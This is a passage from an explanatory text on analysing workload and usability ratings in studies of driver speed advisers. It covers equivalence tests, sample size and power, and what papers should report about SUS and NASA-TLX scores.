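A difference that is not significant may still be real and important. Piersigilli and Caruso found that workload was 0.20 points higher with suggestions during the event than before it, which was not significant (p = 0.14). But the confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.44, so the data are consistent with no difference and also with one about two-thirds the size of the highly significant 0.63-point gap between "during" and "after".

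To show that two advisers are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test. Before the study, they choose the largest difference they would ignore, such as 5 SUS points. Afterwards, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies between −5 and 5.

Suppose that 16 drivers rate adviser A an average of 2 points above adviser B, and the differences between each driver's two ratings have a standard deviation of 15. The 90% confidence interval for the average difference runs from −4.6 to 8.6. The study found neither a significant difference nor equivalence, because it was too small to tell. Even if the two advisers were exactly equal, researchers would need about 80 drivers for an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent within 5 points.

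Small samples matter most when a developer wants to argue that a safer adviser does not increase drivers' workload. A study of 16 people that finds "no significant increase in workload" is weak support for that claim, because it could easily have missed an increase of 10 points on the Task Load Index.

### What a paper should report

Other researchers can use a score only if they know how it came about. For either form, a paper should give:

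- the exact questions, their language, both ends of the scale and any conversion or rounding
- for the TLX, the formula, the average for each subscale and the direction of the performance question
- what people did before each rating, how soon afterwards they gave it and whether they had a practice drive
- the order of the drives, and how many people started, finished and dropped out
- the average and standard deviation for each version, and the average difference between versions with its own standard deviation and confidence interval

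Papers often leave out the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings, which readers can't work out from the other figures. Meng and colleagues give standard deviations of 14.0 and 10.0 for their two conditions. If the operators' two ratings were unrelated, their differences would have a standard deviation of about 17, and a researcher would need about 17 people to repeat the study with 80% power. If the ratings correlated at 0.8, the standard deviation would be about 8.5, and the researcher would need about 6 people.

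Including a drive without advice also helps. MeasuringU notes that a shared reference task may reduce the differences between raters. If studies of speed advice all included the same drive without advice, readers could compare how much each adviser added to the ratings for that drive, even when the drivers in one study rated everything higher.

The best option is to publish every person's answers. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* does this in a table that takes up less than a page. The table shows that individual averages for the same work ranged from 2.33 to 11.33, and readers who reject the overall score, as Bolton and colleagues do, can use it to analyse the six subscales themselves.
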